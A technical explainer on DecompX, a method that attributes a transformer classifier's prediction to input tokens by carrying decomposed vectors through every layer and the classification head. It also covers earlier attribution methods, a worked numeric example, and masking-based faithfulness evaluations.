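# DecompX: attributing a transformer's prediction to its input tokens by propagating decomposed vectors

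## Token attribution before DecompX, and the step taken by GlobEnc

DecompX explains the output of a text classifier built on a transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies most current language models. For a sentence and a label such as "positive", it gives each word or word piece a share of the classifier's score for that label, with a plus or minus sign. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023, *DecompX*) built it largely from parts that other researchers had developed over the preceding four years, and from GlobEnc, an earlier method by four of the same five people.

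### What a BERT-type classifier does with a sentence

Nearly all of this work uses BERT as its test case, a model trained on books and Wikipedia (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). BERT splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special [CLS] token in front. Each token starts as a vector that encodes the token and its position. In the common "base" size, each vector is a list of 768 numbers, and twelve encoder layers update all the vectors in turn. To classify the sentence, a small classification head uses the final [CLS] vector to compute a logit, or raw score, for each class. A last step converts the logits into probabilities.

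The head has access only to the [CLS] position, so whatever the words of the sentence contribute must have moved there somewhere in the twelve layers. The methods below try to trace that movement.

Each layer runs through the same six steps, in the order that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, laid down for the original transformer:

1. Self-attention. For each position i, the layer computes attention weights αᵢⱼ, one for every position j, which add up to 1. A learned matrix turns each incoming vector xⱼ into a value vector, and the output at i is the weighted sum of the value vectors. BERT-base does this with twelve "heads" in parallel and combines the results through another matrix.
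2. A residual connection, which adds the position's own incoming vector to the attention output.
3. Layer normalization. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias.
4. A feed-forward network (FFN): one matrix, then a non-linear activation function on each entry, then a second matrix. It treats every position separately.
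5. A second residual connection, around the FFN.
6. A second layer normalization.

Only self-attention moves information between tokens. The other five steps still matter for attribution, because they decide how much of what has moved survives.

### Attribution, faithfulness and plausibility

A token attribution scores how much an input token contributed to an output. People usually see these scores as a heat map over the sentence, which can look right even when the scores are wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier papers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, often measured by its agreement with the words that human annotators mark as reasons. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computes. In their example, a judge reads a prediction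 of whether someone will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. Their proposal leaves open what to measure faithfulness against, and that choice is the weak point of the GlobEnc experiments.

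### Attention weights and vector norms

Attention weights are the obvious source of token attributions, because they already show how much each position draws on every other. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared them with gradient-based importance scores. On two sets of film reviews, the average rank correlation was only 0.37 to 0.40, where 1 is full agreement. They could also often find very different weights that gave the same prediction. For one negative review, the output was 0.01 both with the original weights, which highlighted "waste", and with substitute weights that highlighted "was".

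Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search treats the weights as independent of the parameters that compute them. The dispute mostly concerned an older type of network with a single attention mechanism, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, so it settles little about BERT.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) gives a more direct reason to distrust attention weights in transformers. Position i receives the product αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) from position j, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the value vector after the output matrix. A large weight on a very short vector therefore contributes almost nothing, so Kobayashi and colleagues measure the norm, or length, of the whole product, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖. The two measures differ on the separator token that BERT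 places after each sentence. This token receives very large attention weights, yet earlier researchers had found that changing those weights made no difference to BERT's word predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and vector length for this token, which means that high weights tend to fall on short vectors and the two largely cancel.

### Rollout across layers

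A norm describes only one layer. From the second layer on, each position already holds a mixture of information from several tokens, so a high score for position j is no longer a high score for the word at j. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout, which accounts for this mixing by multiplying the layers' attention tables together. The product of the weights along each path gives the flow along that path, and the sum over all paths gives the total flow from an input token to a final position.

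To account for the residual connection, rollout replaces each attention table A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the identity table (each token contributes only to itself). In an invented two-token example, [CLS] puts a weight of 0.8 on "awful" and 0.2 on itself, and "awful" attends only to itself. After the correction, [CLS] puts 0.4 on "awful" and 0.6 on itself. Over two such layers, rollout attributes 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64 of the [CLS] position to "awful".

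The equal split is an assumption, and for BERT a poor one. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the norm analysis to the first residual connection and the first layer normalization. The residual is easy, since it belongs wholly to the token's own position. Normalization looks harder because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the parts at once. But one can compute that number from the full vector y and then divide every part by it:

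g(yⱼ) = (yⱼ − m(yⱼ)) / s(y) × γ

Here m is the mean, s the standard deviation and γ the learned weights. The parts add up exactly to the normalized vector, apart from the bias. They used this decomposition to measure how much of a position's output comes from other tokens. In BERT-base the share was 19%, compared with 97% based on raw attention weights and 49% under the half-and-half rule. Replacing 0.4 with 0.19 in the invented example lowers the share of "awful" from 0.64 to 0.34.

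Abnar and Zuidema had warned that they were making many simplifying assumptions. On a small model trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural, final-layer rollout correlated well with the effect of blanking out words (0.71, against 0.29 for raw attention). On a compact BERT variant for film-review sentiment, rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses the technique, with the proviso that it describes propagation through attention, not the exact evolution of the model's internal vectors.

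### Gradient×input and integrated gradients

Gradient methods relate the output to the input without analyzing the layers in between. The gradient measures how much the output changes for a tiny change in each input number, and gradient×input multiplies it by the input. In a linear model, this product is coefficient times value, which is the input's contribution to the output. To get one score per token, some researchers sum the products over the token's vector, which keeps the sign, and others take the norm of the products, which loses it.

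The gradient at an input can miss that input's influence where the function flattens out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit even though it alone determines the output. They propose integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the real one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient is ½ and the difference is 2, which gives the correct attribution of 1.

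The attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. The method requires choosing a baseline, and for text the candidates include a zero vector and a row of mask tokens. The 2017 paper also argued that its method was the only one to meet certain reasonable requirements. Other researchers found counterexamples, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) later gave sets of axioms that only this method satisfies, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

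### GlobEnc

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) combined the vector-based techniques and extended the analysis to the end of the layer. Within each layer, it splits the attention output by source token, adds the first residual and applies the exact split of the first normalization, all as in the 2021 work. It skips the FFN because the activation function is non-linear and does not distribute over a sum. The second residual connection passes the split vectors on unchanged, and GlobEnc splits the second normalization by the same rule as the first. The FFN affects the result only indirectly, through the standard deviation by which the second normalization divides.

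The norms of the resulting vectors form the layer's table. Rollout then multiplies the twelve tables, without the half-and-half correction for residual connections because the tables already include them. The [CLS] row of the product gives each input token's attribution score.

To test it, Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks: SST-2 (sentiment of film-review sentences), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and HateXplain (hate speech). They computed the Spearman correlation between each method's ranking of the tokens and the ranking by the norm of gradient×input. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. All rows below use rollout.

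| What the layer tables include | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, half-and-half residual | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Vector norms | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms, half-and-half residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, actual first residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same plus first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
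| GlobEnc (both residuals, both normalizations) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Most of the gain comes from using norms and from replacing the assumed residual with the true one. The full GlobEnc method adds only another 0.03 to 0.06. Rollout also matters, since the last layer's table alone reaches only 0.41 on SST-2. GlobEnc also scored highest for BERT-large (0.83 on SST-2) and for ELECTRA (0.64), which has a different training objective.

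In the second row from the bottom, including the first normalization lowers the SST-2 correlation from 0.73 to −0.21, even though that normalization is a real part of the computation and its split is exact. The correlation also collapses in BERT-large and ELECTRA. Rollout is probably not the cause, since the variant also did badly when Modarressi and colleagues compared single layers with a gradient-based table for the same layer.

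Modarressi and colleagues looked instead at the learned weights γ. In both normalizations, a few weights lie at least three standard deviations from the mean, and the second normalization tends to shrink the coordinates that the first inflates. An analysis that stops between the two would therefore use distorted vectors that the second normalization later corrects. They "speculate" that this is the cause, which is a reasonable guess given the strong negative correlations between the two sets of outliers.

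A larger reservation is that a correlation of 0.77 with gradient×input is evidence of faithfulness only if gradient×input is itself faithful, which was in doubt. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues added artificial tokens that determined the label to the training data, checked that the model had learned to rely on them, and tested whether each method ranked them first. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple cases. In one SST-2 example, the word "eastwood" got the highest score from the plain gradient norm and the lowest from gradient×input. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) chose the plain gradient norm for BERT because of these results.

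The match with the GlobEnc test is imperfect, because Bastings and colleagues summed the products, whereas the GlobEnc test takes their norm. Still, the table shows that GlobEnc agrees with one family of explanations much better than raw attention does. Checking whether either of them tracks the model requires tests that change the input.

### ALTI, and the gaps that remained

In the same year Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, questioned the use of norms. Their method, ALTI, starts from the 2021 split of the attention block, up to the first normalization, and also ends with rollout. It differs in how it turns a vector into a score. The usual L2 norm squares every entry, so a few outlier coordinates can dominate it, and it takes no account of direction. ALTI uses the L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences,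 between a token's part Tⱼ and the whole output y:

cⱼ = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − Tⱼ‖₁), rescaled so that the scores sum to 1

Suppose y = (2, 1) is the sum of two token vectors, T₁ = (4, 1) and T₂ = (−2, 0). The L2 norm gives the second token about a third of the credit, although its vector points away from y, while ALTI gives it zero.

Ferrando and colleagues also tried adding the second normalization to ALTI and found the effect negligible. This is hard to reconcile with the GlobEnc result, where the normalization was decisive, unless the collapse came largely from squaring the outlier coordinates. Their finding therefore suggests that the choice of norm was part of the problem.

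A year later, Modarressi and colleagues presented DecompX and named three shortcomings that GlobEnc and ALTI share. Both leave out the FFN, which holds about two thirds of the weights in a BERT layer. Both also reduce each vector to a single number before passing it to the next layer, whereas DecompX passes on the vector itself. Rollout then uses only the vectors' lengths, so it can't distinguish two vectors of equal length that point in different directions, even though the next layer's matrices may amplify one and nearly erase the other. Finally, both methods stop at the final [CLS] vector, before the classification head. Their scores are therefore the same for every class, and a word that counted against the prediction can rank as high as one that counted for it.

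## How DecompX splits a prediction among the input tokens

DecompX stores every internal vector of the network as a sum, with one term for each input token. If xᵢ is the vector at position i on entry to a layer, and the sentence has N tokens, then

xᵢ = Σₖ x(i←k), with k running from 1 to N.

The decomposed vector x(i←k) is the part of xᵢ that DecompX assigns to input token k, and it has as many entries as xᵢ. At the input, each position holds only its own token, so x(i←i) equals xᵢ and all the other parts are zero. Special tokens such as [CLS] count as input tokens and get their own parts.

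Modarressi and colleagues then carry the parts through every step of every layer, alongside the model's ordinary computation. Some steps use numbers that depend on whole vectors, namely the attention weights, the standard deviations in the normalizations and the slopes of the activation function. DecompX takes these numbers from the ordinary run and treats them as constants when it processes the parts. Each step is then a matrix multiplication, a rescaling or an addition, all of which distribute over a sum.

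The number of vectors DecompX tracks per layer grows with the square of the sentence length. A sentence of 25 tokens has 25 vectors per layer in the ordinary run and 625 in the decomposed one.

### Attention and the first residual connection

Let αʰᵢⱼ be the weight that attention head h at position i puts on position j, and let Wʰ be that head's value matrix multiplied by its section of the output matrix. Token k's part of the attention output at position i is

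z(i←k) = Σₕ Σⱼ αʰᵢⱼ x(j←k) Wʰ

After the first layer, the vector at any position may contain contributions from any token. The formula therefore adds up token k's contributions from every position j. DecompX uses the attention weights α as the model computed them and doesn't explain their values.

The residual connection adds the incoming vector, part by part:

z⁺(i←k) = z(i←k) + x(i←k)

DecompX splits the residual at position i among the input tokens, crediting each with what it has contributed to that position so far. The single-layer analyses behind GlobEnc attributed the whole residual to position i.

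### Layer normalization

For the normalizations, DecompX reuses the exact split that Kobayashi and colleagues derived. It subtracts each part's own mean and divides every part by the standard deviation of the whole vector. Subtracting separate means causes no error because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Standard deviations don't add up this way, and dividing each part by its own would also make a negligible part as large as a dominant one.

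### The feed-forward network

GlobEnc skipped the FFN because its activation function f is nonlinear. A unit in the FFN receives a number u, the sum of contributions u(k) from the tokens, and outputs f(u).

DecompX replaces the curve with a straight line through the origin and through the point where the unit actually operates. The slope of that line is

θ = f(u) / u

and token k's part of the output is θ × u(k). All the tokens' parts at a given unit share the same slope, so they add up to θu, which is f(u). Every unit at every position has its own slope, and the slopes change from sentence to sentence.

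BERT uses the activation function GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, define as uΦ(u), where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u. Dividing by u gives the slope θ = Φ(u), which is 0.16 at u = −1, 0.5 at u = 0 and 0.84 at u = 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel based the function on a unit that randomly keeps its input, with probability Φ(u), or sets it to zero. DecompX multiplies each token's contribution by this same number, which is always positive, so the contribution never changes sign.

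*FrugalPrompt* (2025), which uses token attribution to shorten prompts for large language models, describes this treatment as a linear approximation of the activation. That description is fair for the division among tokens, which is a convention, but the tokens' shares add up to the activation's exact output because the line meets the activation curve at u.

Other lines also meet the curve there, and Oh and Schuler (2023) use the tangent in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*. For GELU at u = 1, the tangent has a slope of 1.083 and crosses the vertical axis at −0.242. If two tokens contribute 0.75 and 0.25 to this unit, the tangent gives them 0.812 and 0.271, and the leftover −0.242 belongs to neither. Oh and Schuler put such leftovers into a separate vector together with the biases. The line through the origin gives 0.631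 and 0.210 and leaves nothing over, so DecompX has no extra constant to assign. This line requires an activation function that is zero at zero, as GELU, ReLU and tanh are. The logistic sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, so its slope would grow without limit as u approached zero.

After the activation, DecompX multiplies each part by the FFN's second matrix. For the second residual connection, it adds the corresponding part that entered the FFN. It then applies the second normalization by the same rule as the first. The results are the parts x(i←k) that enter the next layer.

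### Two treatments of the biases

The formulas so far leave out the biases, the learned constants that the model adds regardless of the input. Each layer adds them in five places:

- in the attention block, where the value and output biases merge into one vector (the attention weights at a position add up to 1, so every position receives the same amount of value bias);
- in the first normalization;
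- before the activation function of the FFN;
- after the FFN's second matrix;
- in the second normalization.

BERT-base has 62 such bias additions, counting the two in the classification head. None comes from a word, and there is no single correct way to divide them among words. GlobEnc and the 2021 analysis by Kobayashi and colleagues left out the normalization bias.

Modarressi and colleagues offer two versions of DecompX. NoBias drops every bias from the parts. The slopes and standard deviations still come from the real run, biases included, so the parts no longer add up to the model's actual vectors. AbsDot instead gives each token a share of every bias vector b. If v(k) is token k's part at that point, its share is

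ωₖ = |b · v(k)| / Σⱼ |b · v(j)|

and the part becomes v(k) + ωₖb. The shares add up to 1, so the whole bias finds an owner.

The dot product b · v(k) is large when v(k) is long and aligned with b. Modarressi and colleagues argue that a bias affects such parts most. They considered cosine similarity, which measures only direction, but it could assign some of the bias to a part with no length, such as that of a padding token. They present AbsDot as a reasonable choice that did well in preliminary tests, and do not rule out alternatives.

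The argument supports using the dot product better than taking its absolute value. If b is (1, 0) and two tokens have the parts (3, 0) and (−3, 0), AbsDot gives each token half the bias, although the bias points in the same direction as one part and in the opposite direction to the other. Taking the absolute value does prevent the very large shares that can arise when signed dot products nearly cancel. For example, products of 1 and −0.9 sum to 0.1, which would give the tokens 10 and −9 times the bias.

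The authors' BERT code on Hugging Face includes several other rules for dividing the biases. One divides each bias equally, another divides it in proportion to the lengths of the parts, and a third gives all of it to [CLS]. A further option collects the biases in a separate "bias token", much as Oh and Schuler do. The code also computes the AbsDot shares of the attention bias after adding the residual, whereas the paper computes them before, which matters for exact replication.

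The default settings on Hugging Face use AbsDot and the line through the origin. Passing vectors from layer to layer is off by default, so a user who doesn't turn it on gets a separate analysis of each layer.

### From the final [CLS] vector to signed scores

After the last layer, DecompX needs only the parts at the [CLS] position. BERT's classification head has two stages. The pooler multiplies the [CLS] vector by a matrix, adds a bias and applies the tanh activation function. The classifier then multiplies the result by one weight vector per class and adds a bias, which gives the logits.

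DecompX treats the pooler like the first half of an FFN, with tanh(u)/u as the slope. This slope is close to 1 for small u and falls as tanh levels off, to 0.76 at u = 1 and 0.33 at u = 3. If p(k) is token k's part of the pooler's output and w_c is the weight vector for class c, the token's score for that class is

y(c←k) = p(k) · w_c, plus the token's share of the class bias under AbsDot.

This score is a single number. The token's part raises the logit of class c if the score is positive and lowers it if the score is negative. Each class has its own weight vector and therefore its own set of scores. The classifier's weights turn the vectors into numbers, so no norm is needed.

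Under AbsDot, the scores add up to the logit:

Σₖ y(c←k) = y_c

This is completeness without the baseline input that Sundararajan and colleagues and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) include in their definitions. AbsDot divides the whole logit among the tokens, including the part that comes from the model's biases alone. If a classifier's biases favored "positive", for example, AbsDot would spread that effect over the words of each review.

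NoBias scores add up to the logit minus the biases' total contribution. When DecompX holds the attention weights, standard deviations and slopes fixed, the network is a linear function of its input vectors plus a constant. A token's NoBias score is the dot product of its input vector and the corresponding coefficients, which equals gradient×input for this fixed network, summed over the token's vector. In the real network, the gradient also includes changes in the fixed quantities, so the two methods generally give different scores.

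Completeness helps catch implementation mistakes, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. The rule that gives every bias to [CLS] is as complete as AbsDot, and so is a rule that gives the entire logit to the first word.

### A worked example

An invented two-token example is small enough to follow by hand. It has one attention head, whose value and output matrices leave vectors unchanged. It omits the second residual connection, the second normalization and the pooler, so the FFN's output is the logit. The remaining normalization has weights of 1 and no bias.

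Token 1's input vector is (2, 0, 2, 0) and token 2's is (−4, 2, 4, 10). Position 1, which serves as [CLS], gives each token an attention weight of 0.5. The residual connection then adds (2, 0, 2, 0) to token 1's part.

| Stage at position 1 | Part of token 1 | Part of token 2 | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (−2, 1, 2, 5) | (−1, 1, 3, 5) |
| After the residual | (3, 0, 3, 0) | (−2, 1, 2, 5) | (1, 1, 5, 5) |
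| After normalization | (0.75, −0.75, 0.75, −0.75) | (−1.75, −0.25, 0.25, 1.75) | (−1, −1, 1, 1) |
| Input to the GELU unit | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Output of the GELU unit | 0.631 | 0.210 | 0.841 |
| After the output weight of 2 | 1.262 | 0.421 | 1.683 |
| With the bias of 0.4 | 1.562 | 0.521 | 2.083 |

The whole vector (1, 1, 5, 5) has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and each part happens to have a mean of 1.5. The normalization subtracts 1.5 from the entries of each part and divides the results by 2, which gives the third row.

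The GELU unit has weights (1, 0, 1, 1), so it adds the first, third and fourth entries. Token 1 contributes 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.75 = 0.75 and token 2 contributes −1.75 + 0.25 + 1.75 = 0.25. The total input is 1, where the slope is Φ(1) = 0.841, so DecompX multiplies both contributions by 0.841.

Finally, AbsDot divides the bias of 0.4. The products |0.4 × 1.262| and |0.4 × 0.421| are in the ratio 3 to 1, so token 1 gets 0.3 and token 2 gets 0.1. With these shares added, the two scores sum to the logit, 2.083. NoBias would stop one row earlier, at 1.262 and 0.421, so its scores would fall short of the logit by the bias.

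Token 1 supplies three quarters of the logit. A method based on norms would rank token 2 higher, because its normalized part has a length of 2.5 and token 1's has a length of 1.5. Token 2's part is longer because of its entries −1.75 and 1.75, but these cancel when the unit adds them. ALTI's distance measure takes direction into account, but it would still give token 2 all the credit, because the whole vector has an L1 norm of 4 and its distance is 4 from token 1's part and 3 from token 2's. Both measures are computed before the later weights act on the parts, and in this example those weights remove most of what made token 2 look important. The numbers were chosen to produce a reversal, so they show that one can happen, but not how often it does in BERT.

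The sign of a score shows whether a token counts for or against a class. Suppose a second class's logit comes from another GELU unit, which takes only the fourth entry as input, with an output weight of 1 and no bias. Token 1 contributes −0.75 to this unit and token 2 contributes 1.75. The total is again 1 and the slope again 0.841, so token 1 counts against the second class with a score of −0.631, and token 2 counts for it with a score of 1.472. The two scores add up to the logit, 0.841.

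The predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits, which is 1.242 in favor of the first class. Token 1 contributes 1.562 + 0.631 = 2.193 to that difference, and token 2 contributes 0.521 − 1.472 = −0.951. Token 2 has a positive score for the predicted class, but it raises the other logit by more, so it pulls the prediction toward the other class. The scores for the predicted class alone don't show this effect.

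### Question answering

The same procedure works for any head that processes the final vectors through steps DecompX can split. In an appendix, Modarressi and colleagues extend it to models that answer a question by marking a span of a given text. These models have a start head and an end head, which score each position as a possible start or end of the answer. DecompX would split the vector at the chosen position instead of the [CLS] vector, giving each input token one score for the answer's start and another for its end. The appendix gives the equations but no tests, and the question-answering class in the released BERT code has no DecompX option.

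## Masking tests by the authors and by others

The main evidence that DecompX is faithful comes from tests that change the input, because neither completeness nor agreement with gradient×input establishes faithfulness. If a token matters to a prediction, hiding it should change the prediction.

### The 2023 tests

Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on the three GlobEnc datasets (SST-2, MNLI and HateXplain) and on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In an appendix, they report results for RoBERTa-base, a version of BERT with a different training recipe. For each input, they rank the tokens with an attribution method and mask the top K percent, for several values of K.

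Their main metric is AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. Let p(x) be the probability of the class that the model originally predicted, and let x_K be the input with the top K percent of its tokens masked. Then

AOPC = the average over K of p(x) − p(x_K),

averaged again over all the inputs. A high value means that the method found tokens the prediction depended on. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, call this version comprehensiveness. If the lowest-ranked tokens go first, they call it sufficiency, and a low value is better. Both metrics remain in use, for example in the tests of *DePass* (2025), a later decomposition method, on Llama and Qwen models.

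Modarressi and colleagues also measured the classifier's accuracy on the masked inputs, and how well a new model performed when trained only on the tokens that each method selected. The new model is tested on the same kind of text it was trained on. But its success shows only that the selected tokens are informative about the label, and the original classifier may have relied on other tokens.

DecompX consistently did better than the existing methods. These are the AOPC values for masking the most important tokens:

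| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| DecompX without the classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

The full method's lead over the best rival ranges from 0.072 on QNLI to 0.211 on SST-2. DecompX also did better in the opposite test, which masks the least important tokens. When the classifier saw only the top 10% of tokens in SST-2, or two or three tokens in a sentence of average length, its accuracy fell by 2.64 points with DecompX's selection, 7.34 with that of the best vector-based rival, and 15.6 with that of the best gradient-based one.

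### What the classification head contributes

The last row of the table shows an ablation, a version of DecompX with one component removed. This version stops at the final [CLS] vector and ranks each token by the length of its part of that vector. On SST-2 its AOPC is less than half that of the full method and below all three other methods. On HateXplain it falls below ALTI and integrated gradients, and on QNLI it is level with integrated gradients. It leads only on MNLI, by a small margin (0.012). Most of DecompX's advantage in these tests therefore depends on its last step.

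Removing the biases, by contrast, changes the results little and slightly improves them on three of the four datasets. The choice between AbsDot and NoBias therefore hardly matters for ranking tokens.

Modarressi and colleagues also attribute an improvement to passing whole vectors between layers instead of using rollout. They support this with a plot whose caption doesn't name the dataset, and the results in their tables are less consistent. The fairest comparison is between DecompX without the head and a version of GlobEnc that includes the FFN, because both cover the same components and stop at the same point. In this comparison, DecompX does better on three datasets but worse on SST-2 (0.288 against 0.326).

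Modarressi and colleagues say the head matters so much because it carries essential information. As in the worked example, a long part can have little effect once the later weights are applied to it.

But the head also gives the scores a sign, which the scores of the other methods in the table lack. GlobEnc and ALTI produce unsigned scores by design, and Modarressi and colleagues used L2 norms for the gradient methods. The sign alone can make a large difference to AOPC. Suppose three tokens contribute +2, −1.5 and +1 to the predicted class's logit minus the other class's, and masking a token removes exactly its contribution. The predicted class starts with a probability of 0.818.

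| Masking order | Probability after one token | After two | After three | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By signed score: +2, +1, −1.5 | 0.378 | 0.182 | 0.500 | 0.464 |
| By size: +2, −1.5, +1 | 0.378 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.281 |

Both rankings use the correct sizes. The second does worse only because it masks a token that was lowering the prediction's probability, so the probability rises again.

The SST-2 result fits this reading but doesn't prove it. An average fall of 0.627 leaves the predicted class with an average probability of at most 0.373, so on average the model gave the opposite label the higher probability after masking. We would expect this if the words that counted against the prediction were masked last. But the model still assigns a label to a nearly empty sentence, and for many inputs that label will be the opposite one.

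Two comparisons would separate the readings. The first would rank tokens by the absolute value of DecompX's final scores, which keeps the head's weights and discards the sign. If DecompX kept most of its lead, the head's information would explain it. The second would restore the sign to the gradient methods' scores by summing the products over each token's vector instead of taking the norm. If integrated gradients then did as well as DecompX, much of DecompX's original lead over it would come from how the experimenters scored the baseline.

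Without those runs, my guess is no better than anyone's, but the largest drop is on sentiment, which favors the sign as the explanation because film reviews often mix praise with complaint.

### Independent comparisons

Edin and colleagues compared DecompX with seven other methods on twelve public models built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The other methods were final-layer attention, three gradient-based methods and three that perturb the input: LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. LIME and KernelSHAP mask many random combinations of tokens and fit a simple additive model to the results, while occlusion masks one token at a time. In their usual form, all three perturbation methods give signed scores for a particular class, so DecompX was not the only method in the comparison to do so.

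Edin and colleagues call DecompX the best method on 1,000 longer Yelp reviews, which have a median of 52 words. On SNLI, which is the same kind of task as MNLI, they write that LIME and integrated gradients "seem to be better". They show most of the rankings as plots, and they don't make clear whether they ran DecompX, which was designed for encoders, on GPT-2.

DecompX's loss on SNLI seems at odds with the 2023 table, where it beat integrated gradients on MNLI by 0.703 to 0.579. The test may explain part of the difference, because Edin and colleagues computed five of the rival methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, with the same mask token they later used to measure AOPC. Those methods had therefore already used the model's response to masks, while DecompX uses only the original input. This makes its success on Yelp more impressive and its loss on SNLI less damaging.

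Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested six techniques on BigBird-RoBERTa, a RoBERTa variant for longer texts, which they had fine-tuned on SST-2. DecompX and ALTI were the most faithful, ahead of attention, attention rollout and gradient×input. DecompX did well both with and without the classification head. This is hard to reconcile with the BERT-base ablation, in which removing the head reduced AOPC by more than half on the same dataset. The model and the exact metrics differ, so the head may not have such a large effect in other models.

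### An audit of explanation-regularized training

Ferreira and colleagues ran that test to check their tools before using them to study explanation regularization, which trains a classifier both to predict the label and to produce attributions that match the words humans mark as reasons. This is meant to make the classifier rely on those words, and so help it with unfamiliar kinds of text. Ferreira and colleagues asked whether the training makes the classifier rely on them more or only makes the chosen attribution look better.

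They measured agreement with the human-marked words by AUC, the percent chance that a marked token outranks an unmarked one, which is 50 for random scores. When they trained the top layer's attention to match the human choices, its agreement rose from 35.6 to 78.6. DecompX's agreement barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4. Gradient×input and attention rollout also stayed about the same, and ALTI rose modestly, from 59.0 to 64.5. Analyzing each layer, they found the improvement only at the top. The classifier had learned to produce sensible attention weights there, but the computation in the layers below had changed little.

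A further experiment makes it unlikely that the score was flat because DecompX is insensitive to this kind of change. Ferreira and colleagues trained other models with a strict limit on how far the attributions from attention rollout, which covers all the layers, could depart from the human choices. DecompX's agreement then rose to 76.9, and to 81.3 without the head. The limit also lowered the F1 score on the SST-2 test set from 94.4 to 91.1.

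In the audit, both DecompX and ALTI either took too long or ran out of memory on an A100 graphics processor when applied to a set of film reviews averaging 786 tokens, even with only two reviews processed at a time. At that length, DecompX has to track about 618,000 vectors per layer.

### Unnatural inputs

All these results assume that a prediction changes because the masked token was important. It may also change because the model was never trained on sentences with half their words missing. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this the main drawback of the common faithfulness tests.

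Edin and colleagues may have found an example of this in GPT-2, which has no mask token, so they replaced words with its end-of-text token. Replacing the tokens ranked least important changed the prediction about as much as replacing those ranked most important. They suspect that end-of-text tokens in the middle of a sentence disrupted the model regardless of which words they replaced. BERT is better suited to masking because it was pretrained to predict masked words, though never in sentences that were mostly masks.

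One defense of the metrics comes from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022), which found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness were the most reliable of six metrics at scoring relatively faithful attributions above random ones. This is an easy test, however, and a metric that passes it may still misjudge which of two good methods is more faithful.

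*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) changes the masking test by replacing tokens with generated text that resembles the model's normal input. Results were consistent across different generators, but not across other ways of replacing tokens. According to the paper, natural inputs are especially important for off-the-shelf models, so unnatural inputs may be less of a problem for the fine-tuned classifiers in the DecompX tests.

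Another option, soft masking, keeps each token's input vector with a probability equal to the token's score, and otherwise sets the vector to zero. A method that gives higher scores therefore keeps more of the text, as Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power that brings their average to a set target. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 keep 60% of the tokens on average, and their squares keep 42%. To use such a test on DecompX, one would first have to convert its signed scores to numbers between 0 and 1.

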